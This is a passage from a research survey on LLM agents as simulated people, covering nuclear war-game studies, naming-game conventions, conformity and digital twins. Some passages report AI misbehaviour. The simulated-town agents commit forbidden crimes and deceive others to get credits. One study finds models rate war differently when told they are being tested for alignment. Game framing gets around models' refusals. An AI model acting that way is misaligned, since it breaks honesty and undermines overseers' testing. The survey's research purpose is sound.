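| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-4, base version | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

All five models escalated at the start and built up their armed forces, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. The tuned models differed widely. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 occasionally did, even in the neutral scenario.

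The base version of GPT-4 launched about 20 nuclear attacks per run, and once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher average escalation score because the score also depends on how many actions the agents take. Rivera and colleagues' counts imply that GPT-3.5's agents took about twice as many actions as the base model's, and that roughly half of GPT-3.5's score came from posturing. Nuclear attacks made up more than half of the base model's score.

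The base and tuned versions of GPT-4 received different prompts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of tuning. The base model could read less text at once, so the team left the history of past actions out of its prompt and included only the summaries of their consequences. The team reports that changes to the prompt made no significant difference in its checks.

The base model's choices may also reflect randomness more than aggression. Base models are poor at following instructions, and this one's choices may have depended little on what the options meant. An agent picking at random from 27 actions would choose each one 3.7% of the time, so one or two nuclear options would make up about 4% to 7% of its choices. Either way, the model's behaviour doesn't show what people would do. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar games tend to be more cautious than their agents,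 but that comparison relies on other studies with different games.

### Experts and simulated teams

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same game to language models and to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Teams advised the US president during a stand-off near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. In the first move, they set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In each simulated game, one model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o) wrote the discussion of a whole team of six and then its decisions. Each model played 80 games.

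GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates that were not statistically significantly different from the experts' rates. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the study could have missed moderate differences. Where the models did differ significantly from the experts, they were not always more aggressive. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. In the second move, all three favoured a surge in defence production, but their other preferences varied.

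The experts were often aggressive too. The human teams had a 94% probability of acting aggressively in the second move after aggressive actions in the first, and a 65% probability after de-escalatory actions. The models' probability after de-escalatory actions was 73% to 86%, which is 8 to 21 percentage points higher, with wide margins of error. Most of the aggression in the simulated second move was therefore realistic.

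The discussions were much less realistic than the decisions. Simulated players made short statements and seldom responded to one another except to agree. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when the prompt stressed that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, but the problem remained.

Despite this harmony, the simulated teams' decisions were more aggressive when the model wrote a discussion before deciding. The researchers measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. Discussion brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts. A researcher who read only the transcripts would probably expect milder decisions than the simulated teams made.

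Lamparth and colleagues told the models that a team was made up entirely of strict pacifists or entirely of aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in either move. Such a model might reproduce what an average team does, but it can't show how a change of leader would alter a crisis. The study included no base models, so it doesn't show whether post-training caused the harmony or the lack of response to personality.

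### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

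At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The next table shows how often each model reached or passed three thresholds.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and this turned two of GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear moves into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

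GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it used nuclear weapons 17% of the time. In one such game, which it played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time. In one of these games, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical strikes on the 19th. Claude's peak level of escalation was about the same with and without a deadline.

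The deadline may not have caused the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival or fear of a first strike, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadline from those of the scenario. The samples are also small, since the 17% appears to be one appearance out of six and the 100% eight out of eight.

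*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models single questions and found much lower rates of nuclear use. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and Scale AI, a company that works on military AI. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 76 crises and five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. No model chose to use nuclear force more than 1.9% of the time.

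Part of the gap between this benchmark and Payne's games arises because the benchmark measures nuclear use per decision, while Payne's figure is per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gives the two sides about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it at least once. The other half of the gap may arise because Payne's models faced opponents who responded to their moves. After nuclear-level moves, which include threats, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. A model that answers a single question also has no earlier losses to reverse.

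Jensen and colleagues also found evidence against treating any of these rates as a fixed trait of a model. When they asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

### Training, tone and the scenario

Harmlessness training may reduce violence from such a high starting point that much of it remains. The two versions of GPT-4 are the most direct evidence. Nuclear attacks fell from about 20 per run to none, which seems too large a drop for the missing history to explain fully, although this is one imperfect pair of models from 2023. The effect may also differ between developers. Payne suggests that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a strong but not absolute reluctance to escalate, but admits that he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. Anthropic did much of the early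 work on harmlessness training, yet Claude used nuclear weapons in a larger share of its games than any other model tested. Knowing that a developer has trained a model to be harmless therefore doesn't help much in predicting how it will act in a crisis.

Training might instead affect what a simulated leader says more than what he does. GPT-5.2 described the strikes it ordered on the 19th turn as "strictly limited to military targets", and Lamparth and colleagues' polite teams still made aggressive decisions. Safety training may similarly soften other characters' hostility, but here the actions remain violent. A change in tone can't fully explain the effect of training, though, because GPT-4 and its base version chose different actions.

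A model's restraint also depends on the prompt. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 current models played a leader and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and every model's own average fell too. The models were asked only for a number, so this can't have been a change in tone.

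The added sentence also changed which fact had the largest effect on the rating. It was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, and civilian casualties for 12 with it. This was mainly because the chance of success mattered less, as the relative weight of civilian deaths showed no clear overall increase. A simulated crisis normally contains no such sentence, so a model that looks peaceful in a safety test may be more warlike in a game.

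Presenting the decision as a game can also get around refusals. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models tested took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game about a fictional resource called oranium. In that game, only one country has nuclear weapons, and it wins by launching them.

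As the oranium game suggests, the scenario itself may call for escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the AI players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after the designers gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson don't claim to know why their results differ from Payne's, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

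Payne's rules also reward escalation. On each turn, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead wins the game. The models saw the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that restraint lost them territory. Under these rules, refusing to make concessions may be ordinary competitive play. Instructions had a similar effect on GPT-3.5 in Lamparth and colleagues' game. It fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation, ranked third after protecting American lives and the ships.

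The scenario can't fully explain how models behave, because different models behave differently in the same one. In Payne's scenario about a threatened alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to the threat of a strategic strike and ended after 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Most plausibly, the goals and rules create pressure to escalate, and models differ in how much they resist it. Post-training may be one reason for these differences, but Payne tested no base models.

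The models' training text may also contribute to escalation. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. League and Dawson cite a similar argument by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who describe the training text as heavily skewed towards coercion and deterrence. This would be a source-population effect, but none of these studies tested it by changing the text.

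Of these studies, only Lamparth and colleagues' had humans play the same game as the models. Payne cites it as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than experts, but Lamparth and colleagues claim only that they can be. Payne compares the models in his own games with history, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Real leaders are a poor control group, because nobody dies when a player launches a missile. League and Dawson point out that war games also give human players a strong bias towards action that they wouldn't have in reality. People might also have used nuclear weapons in many of Payne's 21 games, because his rules give territory to whoever escalates further.

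## Groups of agents that influence one another

In Payne's crisis games, each leader reacted to the other's moves, and simulated partisans change their opinions during a debate. When dozens of agents react to one another, small tendencies can build up until the group does something that a test of one agent would not have predicted. The simplest evidence comes from a game where players only have to agree on a name. No name is kinder or safer than another, so a trained preference for kind or harmless answers can't easily explain what the groups do.

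### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how people come to share a convention, such as a word or a greeting, without a leader. In each round, two randomly paired players choose a name from the same list without seeing each other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't, and then they move on to other partners. The rules reward only matches between two players, yet human groups in laboratory versions still end up with a shared name.

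Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play the naming game. Every agent in a group ran on the same tuned model, either Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt listed ten letters to choose from as names, in random order, and the agent's last five rounds. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt included an instruction to maximise its own points but no mention that the agent belonged to a group.

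With every model, groups settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents took about as many rounds as smaller groups, and agents also agreed on a letter when the list contained all 26.

### A bias without biased individuals

Since every letter earns the same points, each should win about equally often. With the full alphabet, groups settled on A, which agents already strongly preferred before the first round. But some letters also won more often than others when individual agents had no measurable preference. The clearest test of this offered only Q and M.

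| Model | Agents with no history that chose M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 49% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 50% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 |

The result for Claude is weak, because unbiased groups would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The Llama results are far too lopsided to be due to chance.

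Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the third round. After a match, an agent repeated its letter about 99% of the time. After a mismatch, it nearly always switched to its partner's letter. Agents treated M and Q alike until they had mismatched twice. An agent that had played M and then Q, while its partners played Q and then M, chose M 85% of the time in the next round. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Across all histories, agents chose M 56% of the time in the third round. M then produced more matches, which led more agents to repeat it.

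The bias therefore appears in an agent's response to certain histories but not in its first choice. A researcher could find it by testing one agent, but only with the right histories. Researchers would not normally think to check whether a simulated person who has failed twice prefers M to Q.

People may have quirks like this too, but one person's quirk would often cancel out another's. In these groups, all 24 agents ran on the same model and had the same quirk, so nothing cancelled it out. Ashery and colleagues think the collective bias may be specific to language models and call for tests with people.

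### How many agents can overturn a convention

The team then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always played the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
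| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 groups kept M until committed agents outnumbered the rest by two to one. In an experiment with people that Ashery and colleagues cite, the threshold was about 25%. Claude groups came closest to this threshold. The Llama 3 figures are less certain because each comes from only three runs, with agents that remembered three rounds instead of five.

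These differences affect simulations of how a committed minority changes a social norm. The same experiment could show that change requires no committed agents or that it requires two-thirds of the population to be committed, depending on the model and on which of two meaningless letters the group started with.

### Larger groups

Flint, Aiello and colleagues varied the number of agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. An agent that remembers five rounds and chooses between two names can have 1,365 different histories. For each history, the team recorded once how likely a model was to choose each name, then had the simulated agents draw their choices from a table of these probabilities. Running thousands of agents therefore took little compute, and everything the groups did followed from how a single agent responds to its history.

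The experiments tested four tuned models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, on 11 pairs of socially meaningful words. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that individual agents already had and sometimes created a new one. Interaction could also reverse a preference, as when individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly the same preferences across all four models, yet QwQ and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

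Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents showed no individual preference between "White" and "African", but groups increasingly settled on "African" as they grew.

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches can spread either word to everyone before a slight bias has much effect. In a large group, chance averages out and the bias determines which word the group adopts. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents for one model and word pair to about 10,000 for another. A few large Llama groups never reached agreement.

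A researcher who tries out a simulation with ten agents might therefore see both outcomes and conclude that the result could go either way, then get the same outcome every time with a thousand. Flint and colleagues found that bias grew with group size not only in one-word exchanges but also when agents gave short reasons for their choices. They had no human groups for comparison, so it is unknown whether people would become as predictable.

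### Following the majority

In the naming game, agents have a reason to copy one another because matches earn points. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed the points. They gave each of 50 agents one of two opposing opinions, such as supporting or opposing immigration, or preferring cats or dogs. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others and asked which it wanted to support. The agent didn't see its own previous opinion or any arguments.

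The state of the group is

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

Here N_A agents hold opinion A, N_B agents hold opinion B, and N is the size of the group. The value of m is 1 if everyone holds A, −1 if everyone holds B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. The probability that an agent chooses A closely followed the curve

P(m) = ½ · {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their leaning towards A (or towards B if it is negative). The curve fitted almost all of the 100 opinion pairs in nine models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Qwen3 14B and 32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

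### How copying amplifies a slight preference

Suppose the agents in a large group choose between tea and coffee, and an agent that sees an even split picks tea 55% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the agents choose again at once in each round. The table shows the percentage that choose tea, calculated from the curve above.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
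| Strong copying (β = 2, h = 0.05) | 50 | 55 | 65 | 80 | 93 | 97 | 98 |
| Weak copying (β = 0.8, h = 0.125) | 50 | 55 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 67 |
| Strong copying, coffee majority at start | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A 55% preference becomes nearly unanimous in five rounds when agents copy one another strongly, but levels off at about 70% when they copy weakly. In the last row, the agents have the same slight preference for tea as in the first row, but almost all of them keep choosing coffee because most of the others do.

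The dividing line is β = 1. Near an even split, if m rises by 0.01, the agents' next choices raise it by about 0.01 × β. When β is above 1, each small lead produces a larger one. A majority can then sustain itself even against the agents' leaning, provided that the leaning is weak enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. An agent with a leaning of that size would pick tea 74% of the time when it saw an even split. A coffee majority could thus persist among agents that favour tea by nearly three to one.

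### Majorities against the agents' own leaning

In simulations by De Marzo and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards self-identification. When 90% started with biological sex classification, almost every run stayed there. When 70% did, some runs ended with self-identification and others with biological sex classification. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always ended with renewable energy, whatever the starting split. On the gender question, Llama 3.1 8B agents did not stay with biological sex classification even when a large majority started there.

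The formula predicts that more than 60% of the opinion pairs could get stuck in this way with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. To test the formula directly, the team took 20 opinion pairs for each model and started a large majority of the agents on the opinion they leaned against. The majority generally lasted where the formula predicted it would.

Agents that never change their opinion can have a lasting effect on a group, even after they are removed. The team added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50 ordinary ones. The ordinary agents changed sides and didn't change back when the 35 were removed, though none of them remembered those agents. On renewable energy, even 225 agents with a fixed opinion had no lasting effect.

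The paper describes these groups as individually aligned agents in a misaligned state. "Misaligned" here means the group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach if it started evenly split. This state needn't be harmful, because the definition also covers choices such as pizza or pasta. It would be a failure of alignment in the usual sense only if the agents' original leaning was the better one.

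The study included no people, and its design probably encourages copying. The prompt gives an agent little more than the names of two opinions and a list of who holds each. A real person would also have a previous opinion and reasons for it. Small changes to the introductory sentence altered β and h, in some cases probably by enough to determine whether a group could get stuck. A simulation with detailed personas could behave quite differently.

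### Tests modelled on human conformity

Psychologists often study conformity with a method that Solomon Asch made famous in the 1950s. Actors give the same wrong answer to an easy question, and the experimenter checks whether the real participant goes along with them. Researchers can run the same test on a model by putting the other participants' answers in its prompt.

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models gave the majority's answer more often as the number of other participants grew. Llama-3-8B-Instruct became much less accurate when the others all gave the same answer, but adding participants made little difference when their answers varied. Unanimity therefore seems to matter, not just the presence of a conversation.

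*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that all the models conformed, but ten other participants seldom had a significantly stronger effect than five, and often had a weaker one. The closeness of the group's answer to the model's own mattered more than the size of the group. Models readily adopted answers close to their own and almost never adopted distant ones. A group might therefore lead a model far from its original answer through a series of small steps. The two papers used different tasks and models, which may be why their results differ on the effect of group size. Both sets of results qualitatively resemble human conformity, but they don't establish whether simulated people give way more easily than real ones.

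### Ten agents in a simulated town

A much richer simulation also suggests that agents behave differently depending on which other agents are around them. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Emergence AI, the company that built the platform. Ten agents lived in a simulated town for 15 days. They could talk, trade and vote on laws. They could also steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings, although the rules forbade all three. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it. Four towns each used a different model, and a fifth had agents from all four models. Every town had the same roles, rules, starting conditions, and schedules for live news and weather.

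The rates in the table are the percentage of actions that were punches, thefts or arson.

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Rate in its own town | Rate in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |

In the Claude town, 98% of the 332 votes were in favour of the proposal. The town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases. Typically, an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none left. In the mixed town, three agents survived and votes split much more evenly.

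Grok's crime rate was about ten times lower in the mixed town than in its own. Akkil and colleagues interpret this as restraint learned from better-behaved neighbours. The difference could also arise because the Grok town died out within four days, so the two rates cover different periods, or because its agents had more violence to retaliate against. The mixed town also had only three Grok agents, and even agents on the same model differed widely there. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes, and the third committed 3.

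The published figures come from one run per town, though the developers report broadly similar outcomes from repeated runs. The developers make no causal claims about the models. The towns had no human counterpart, so it is impossible to tell which was the most realistic.

### Does training make agents more conformist?

The naming game offers little support for the plausible idea that raters' preference for agreement makes a tuned agent go along with a majority, because copying a partner after a mismatch is also a sensible way to earn points. Ashery and colleagues also found that some agents in the game were far from agreeable, often treating their partner as an opponent and occasionally giving up points of their own to make the partner lose some.

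De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow the majority more than smaller ones from the same family, although the difference was large only for Qwen2.5. They suggest that more capable models read the list of opinions more accurately. If so, conformity may be partly a side effect of reading the prompt well. All nine of their models were tuned, as were the four in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. That paper describes the contributions of pretraining and post-training as difficult to separate.

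In their one comparison with a base model, Ashery and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B, without its assistant training, every possible history of up to two rounds. The names were two random strings, here called A and B, that they selected because the model chose them about equally often at the start. The base model chose B 51% of the time in the first round, 63% in the second and 59% in the third. The tuned version had shown no bias between the names Q and M until the third round. This kind of bias can therefore arise without tuning.

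In the same figures, the tuned model copied much more than the base model. After a match, the tuned model repeated the winning name about 99% of the time, while the base model repeated B 69% of the time and A only 47%. Some of this gap may come from the tuned model's sampling temperature of 0.5, which makes likely choices even likelier. Applying the same adjustment to the base model would raise the 69% to about 83% but lower the 47% to 43%, so it wouldn't close the gap. The two tests also used different names.

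If the gap is real, tuning gave these agents the consistency a group needs to settle on one name, while the bias towards a particular name was possible without tuning. The agents could have become consistent by learning to follow the game's instructions, without becoming more agreeable. The comparison stops after three rounds, and the team didn't run a group of base models, so this work doesn't show whether such a group would settle on a name at all.

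*Conformity in Large Language Models* also compares pretrained with instruction-tuned models, using exam questions that the other participants all answer the same way. Those participants follow a script, so the comparison measures how one model responds to pressure, not how a group develops. To learn whether training also changes how a group develops, researchers would need to test base and tuned agents both alone and together.

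## Separating the effects of training from the effects of population

Testing base and tuned agents alone and in groups gives four results to compare with human behaviour. In an invented example, people cooperate 45% of the time, and all the simulated players cooperate more often.

| | Alone | In a group | Added by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Tuned model | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
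| Added by tuning | 15 points | 5 points | |

The tuned agents in a group cooperate 45 points more than people do. The share of this excess attributed to tuning depends on whether tuning or the group is added first. If tuning comes first, it adds 15 points, and the group then adds another 15. If the group comes first, it adds 25 points, and tuning adds only 5. Both orders raise cooperation from 60% to 90%, so the data can't show which is right.

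The two answers differ by what statisticians call the interaction term, which is the effect of tuning in a group minus its effect alone:

(90 − 85) − (75 − 60) = −10

If this term were zero, tuning would add the same amount in both settings, and the excess could be split cleanly between tuning and the group. Averaging the two orders would attribute 10 points to tuning and 20 to the group, but that split is only a convention. The mediation analysis in SimBench got a single answer by assuming that a unit of entropy has the same effect in base and tuned models.

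Part of the interaction comes from measuring cooperation in percentages. Base agents in a group already cooperate 85% of the time, so tuning can add at most 15 points. Odds have no such ceiling. Tuning doubles the odds of cooperating for lone agents, from 1.5 to 1 to 3 to 1, and raises them by 59% in a group, from about 5.7 to 1 to 9 to 1. The effect of tuning in a group is therefore a third of its effect on lone agents in percentage points, but about two-thirds in log odds.

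The cause of the 15-point gap between people and the lone base model is just as hard to identify. The gap could come from the model's pretraining text, a mismatch between the simulated sample and the people, or poor role-play by the model. The human figure also has to come from the same setting as the simulated one. If people cooperate 65% of the time in groups, the tuned agents in a group exceed them by 25 points, not 45.

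Real cases can be less clear-cut than this one. Tuning may reduce cooperation, as the internal readings from Llama-3-8B suggested, and a group may develop a bias that no lone agent shows at first, as in the naming game. None of the group experiments described so far covers all four cells of the table. Most of the evidence comes from studies that vary one possible cause and try to hold the others constant.

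### Whose writing and whose ratings

A base model learns from the text of a vast number of writers, but the ratings used to tune it may come from a few dozen people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested whose views models express before and after tuning. The study gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, then compared the probability each model assigned to each answer with how 60 groups of Americans had answered.

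Their score for one question is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answers on the scale and W is the average number of steps by which the model's answers would have to move to match the group's. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always gives the next answer down scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and one that always gives the opposite answer scores 0. The table shows averages over all the questions for two OpenAI models.

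| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The base model matched moderates best and the tuned model, text-davinci-003, matched liberals best, so the lean shifted to the left. But the tuned model matched every group, including liberals, less well than the base model did. Much of this loss probably comes from a narrower range of answers, because the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within each group. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

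Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models moved towards people like the raters described in OpenAI's paper on instruction-following, many of whom were young and had a college degree. This looks like a source-population effect, but they warn against concluding that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models. The raters also can't explain every mismatch. Almost none of the raters in OpenAI's paper were over 65, and the tuned models represented older people poorly, but so did the base models.

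The shift was much smaller at AI21 Labs. Tuning lowered its model's match with very conservative people from 0.805 to 0.778 and barely changed the match with very liberal people, from 0.780 to 0.782. Human feedback may have different effects at different companies. However, the companies published incomplete descriptions of their models, and AI21's base model may already have had some instruction tuning.

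Researchers can isolate the raters' influence by keeping the training method the same and changing who does the rating. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. They then trained versions of seven models on the ratings of one social group at a time, using DPO and an equal number of ratings from each group.

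Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservatives' ratings, mainly in a test of emotional awareness. The difference was 4.7 points in favour of White over Black raters and 3.4 points in favour of women over men. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, so "better" partly means closer to the replies that model scores as sensitive. Its scores agreed with those of human experts in 85% of cases.

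These differences are fairly small, perhaps because people in the same group often disagreed. Agreement within groups on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict for each reply. The raters' influence therefore depends partly on how researchers use their ratings. Ali and colleagues measured how the models behaved as assistants, so their results don't show how much changing the raters would alter a simulated voter or customer.

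### Matching simulated people to real ones

A simulated survey can also go wrong because it represents the wrong people. Suppose 40% of a town's residents support a new tax, but 46% of the volunteers for a survey do. If 58% of simulated volunteers support it, the total error of 18 points has two parts:

58 − 40 = (58 − 46) + (46 − 40)

The 6 points on the right are a sampling effect, and the other 12 come from the simulation. Researchers can measure those 12 points directly by building each simulated person from a real one and asking both the same questions.

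Peng, Gui and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They started with Americans who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and opinions. Each person's "digital twin" was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with all of that person's answers in its prompt. In 19 new studies, 1,784 of these people and their twins answered questions on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation. The studies measured 164 outcomes in total.

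The team measured accuracy by dividing the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 and the twin answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, the accuracy is 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers.

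| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of extra answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, although they helped somewhat in ranking people. Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

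- Twins differ too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Twins rely on stereotypes. The full twins' answers were closer to those of twins with only demographic facts than to those of the real people.
- Twins represent some people better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
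- Twins lean towards certain opinions. They were more trusting of other people, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- Twins are too rational and know too much. They tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions, and they did not fall for some well-known tricks of presentation that influence shoppers.

Some of these findings have simpler explanations than their names suggest. Two sets of answers that cluster near the middle of a scale will be close to each other and far from people's more scattered answers, even if neither set relies on stereotypes. Answers near the middle are also automatically closer to moderate people's views, so the narrowing may explain why the twins are more accurate for moderates.

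The twins were not excessively rational in every experiment. They showed no default effect (a tendency to stay with the preselected option) in a new experiment, but a strong one in a classic experiment. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the published result from its training text. If so, a simulation can reproduce a human bias because the result was in the model's training text, even though the simulated people don't show that bias in general.

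Matching rules out the possibility that these differences arise because the twins represent a different mix of people. Each twin also gets the same questions as its human counterpart, including the same random variations in wording. Matching doesn't show whether the remaining differences come from training text, human ratings or the instructions a company adds to its model, all of which the team mentions as possible sources of the twins' opinions. The model that the paper calls the "base LLM", GPT-4.1, is a tuned model. The team also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got the best results overall with GPT-4.1.

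A twin can also fail because the person's earlier answers don't contain enough information. To check this, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same earlier answers, together with up to 650 real people's responses to the new question. Its correlation with the remaining people's responses stayed below 0.29, not much better than the twins' 0.197, so the twins' weak correlation is not entirely due to the language model. But missing information is a poor explanation for the twins' lean towards certain opinions, because it gives no reason for them all to err in the same direction.

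The amount of detail in a persona prompt is another variable to keep constant. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that more detailed persona descriptions can shift simulated results in a progressive direction. Two simulations of the same town could then show different levels of support for a tax only because one used longer biographies.

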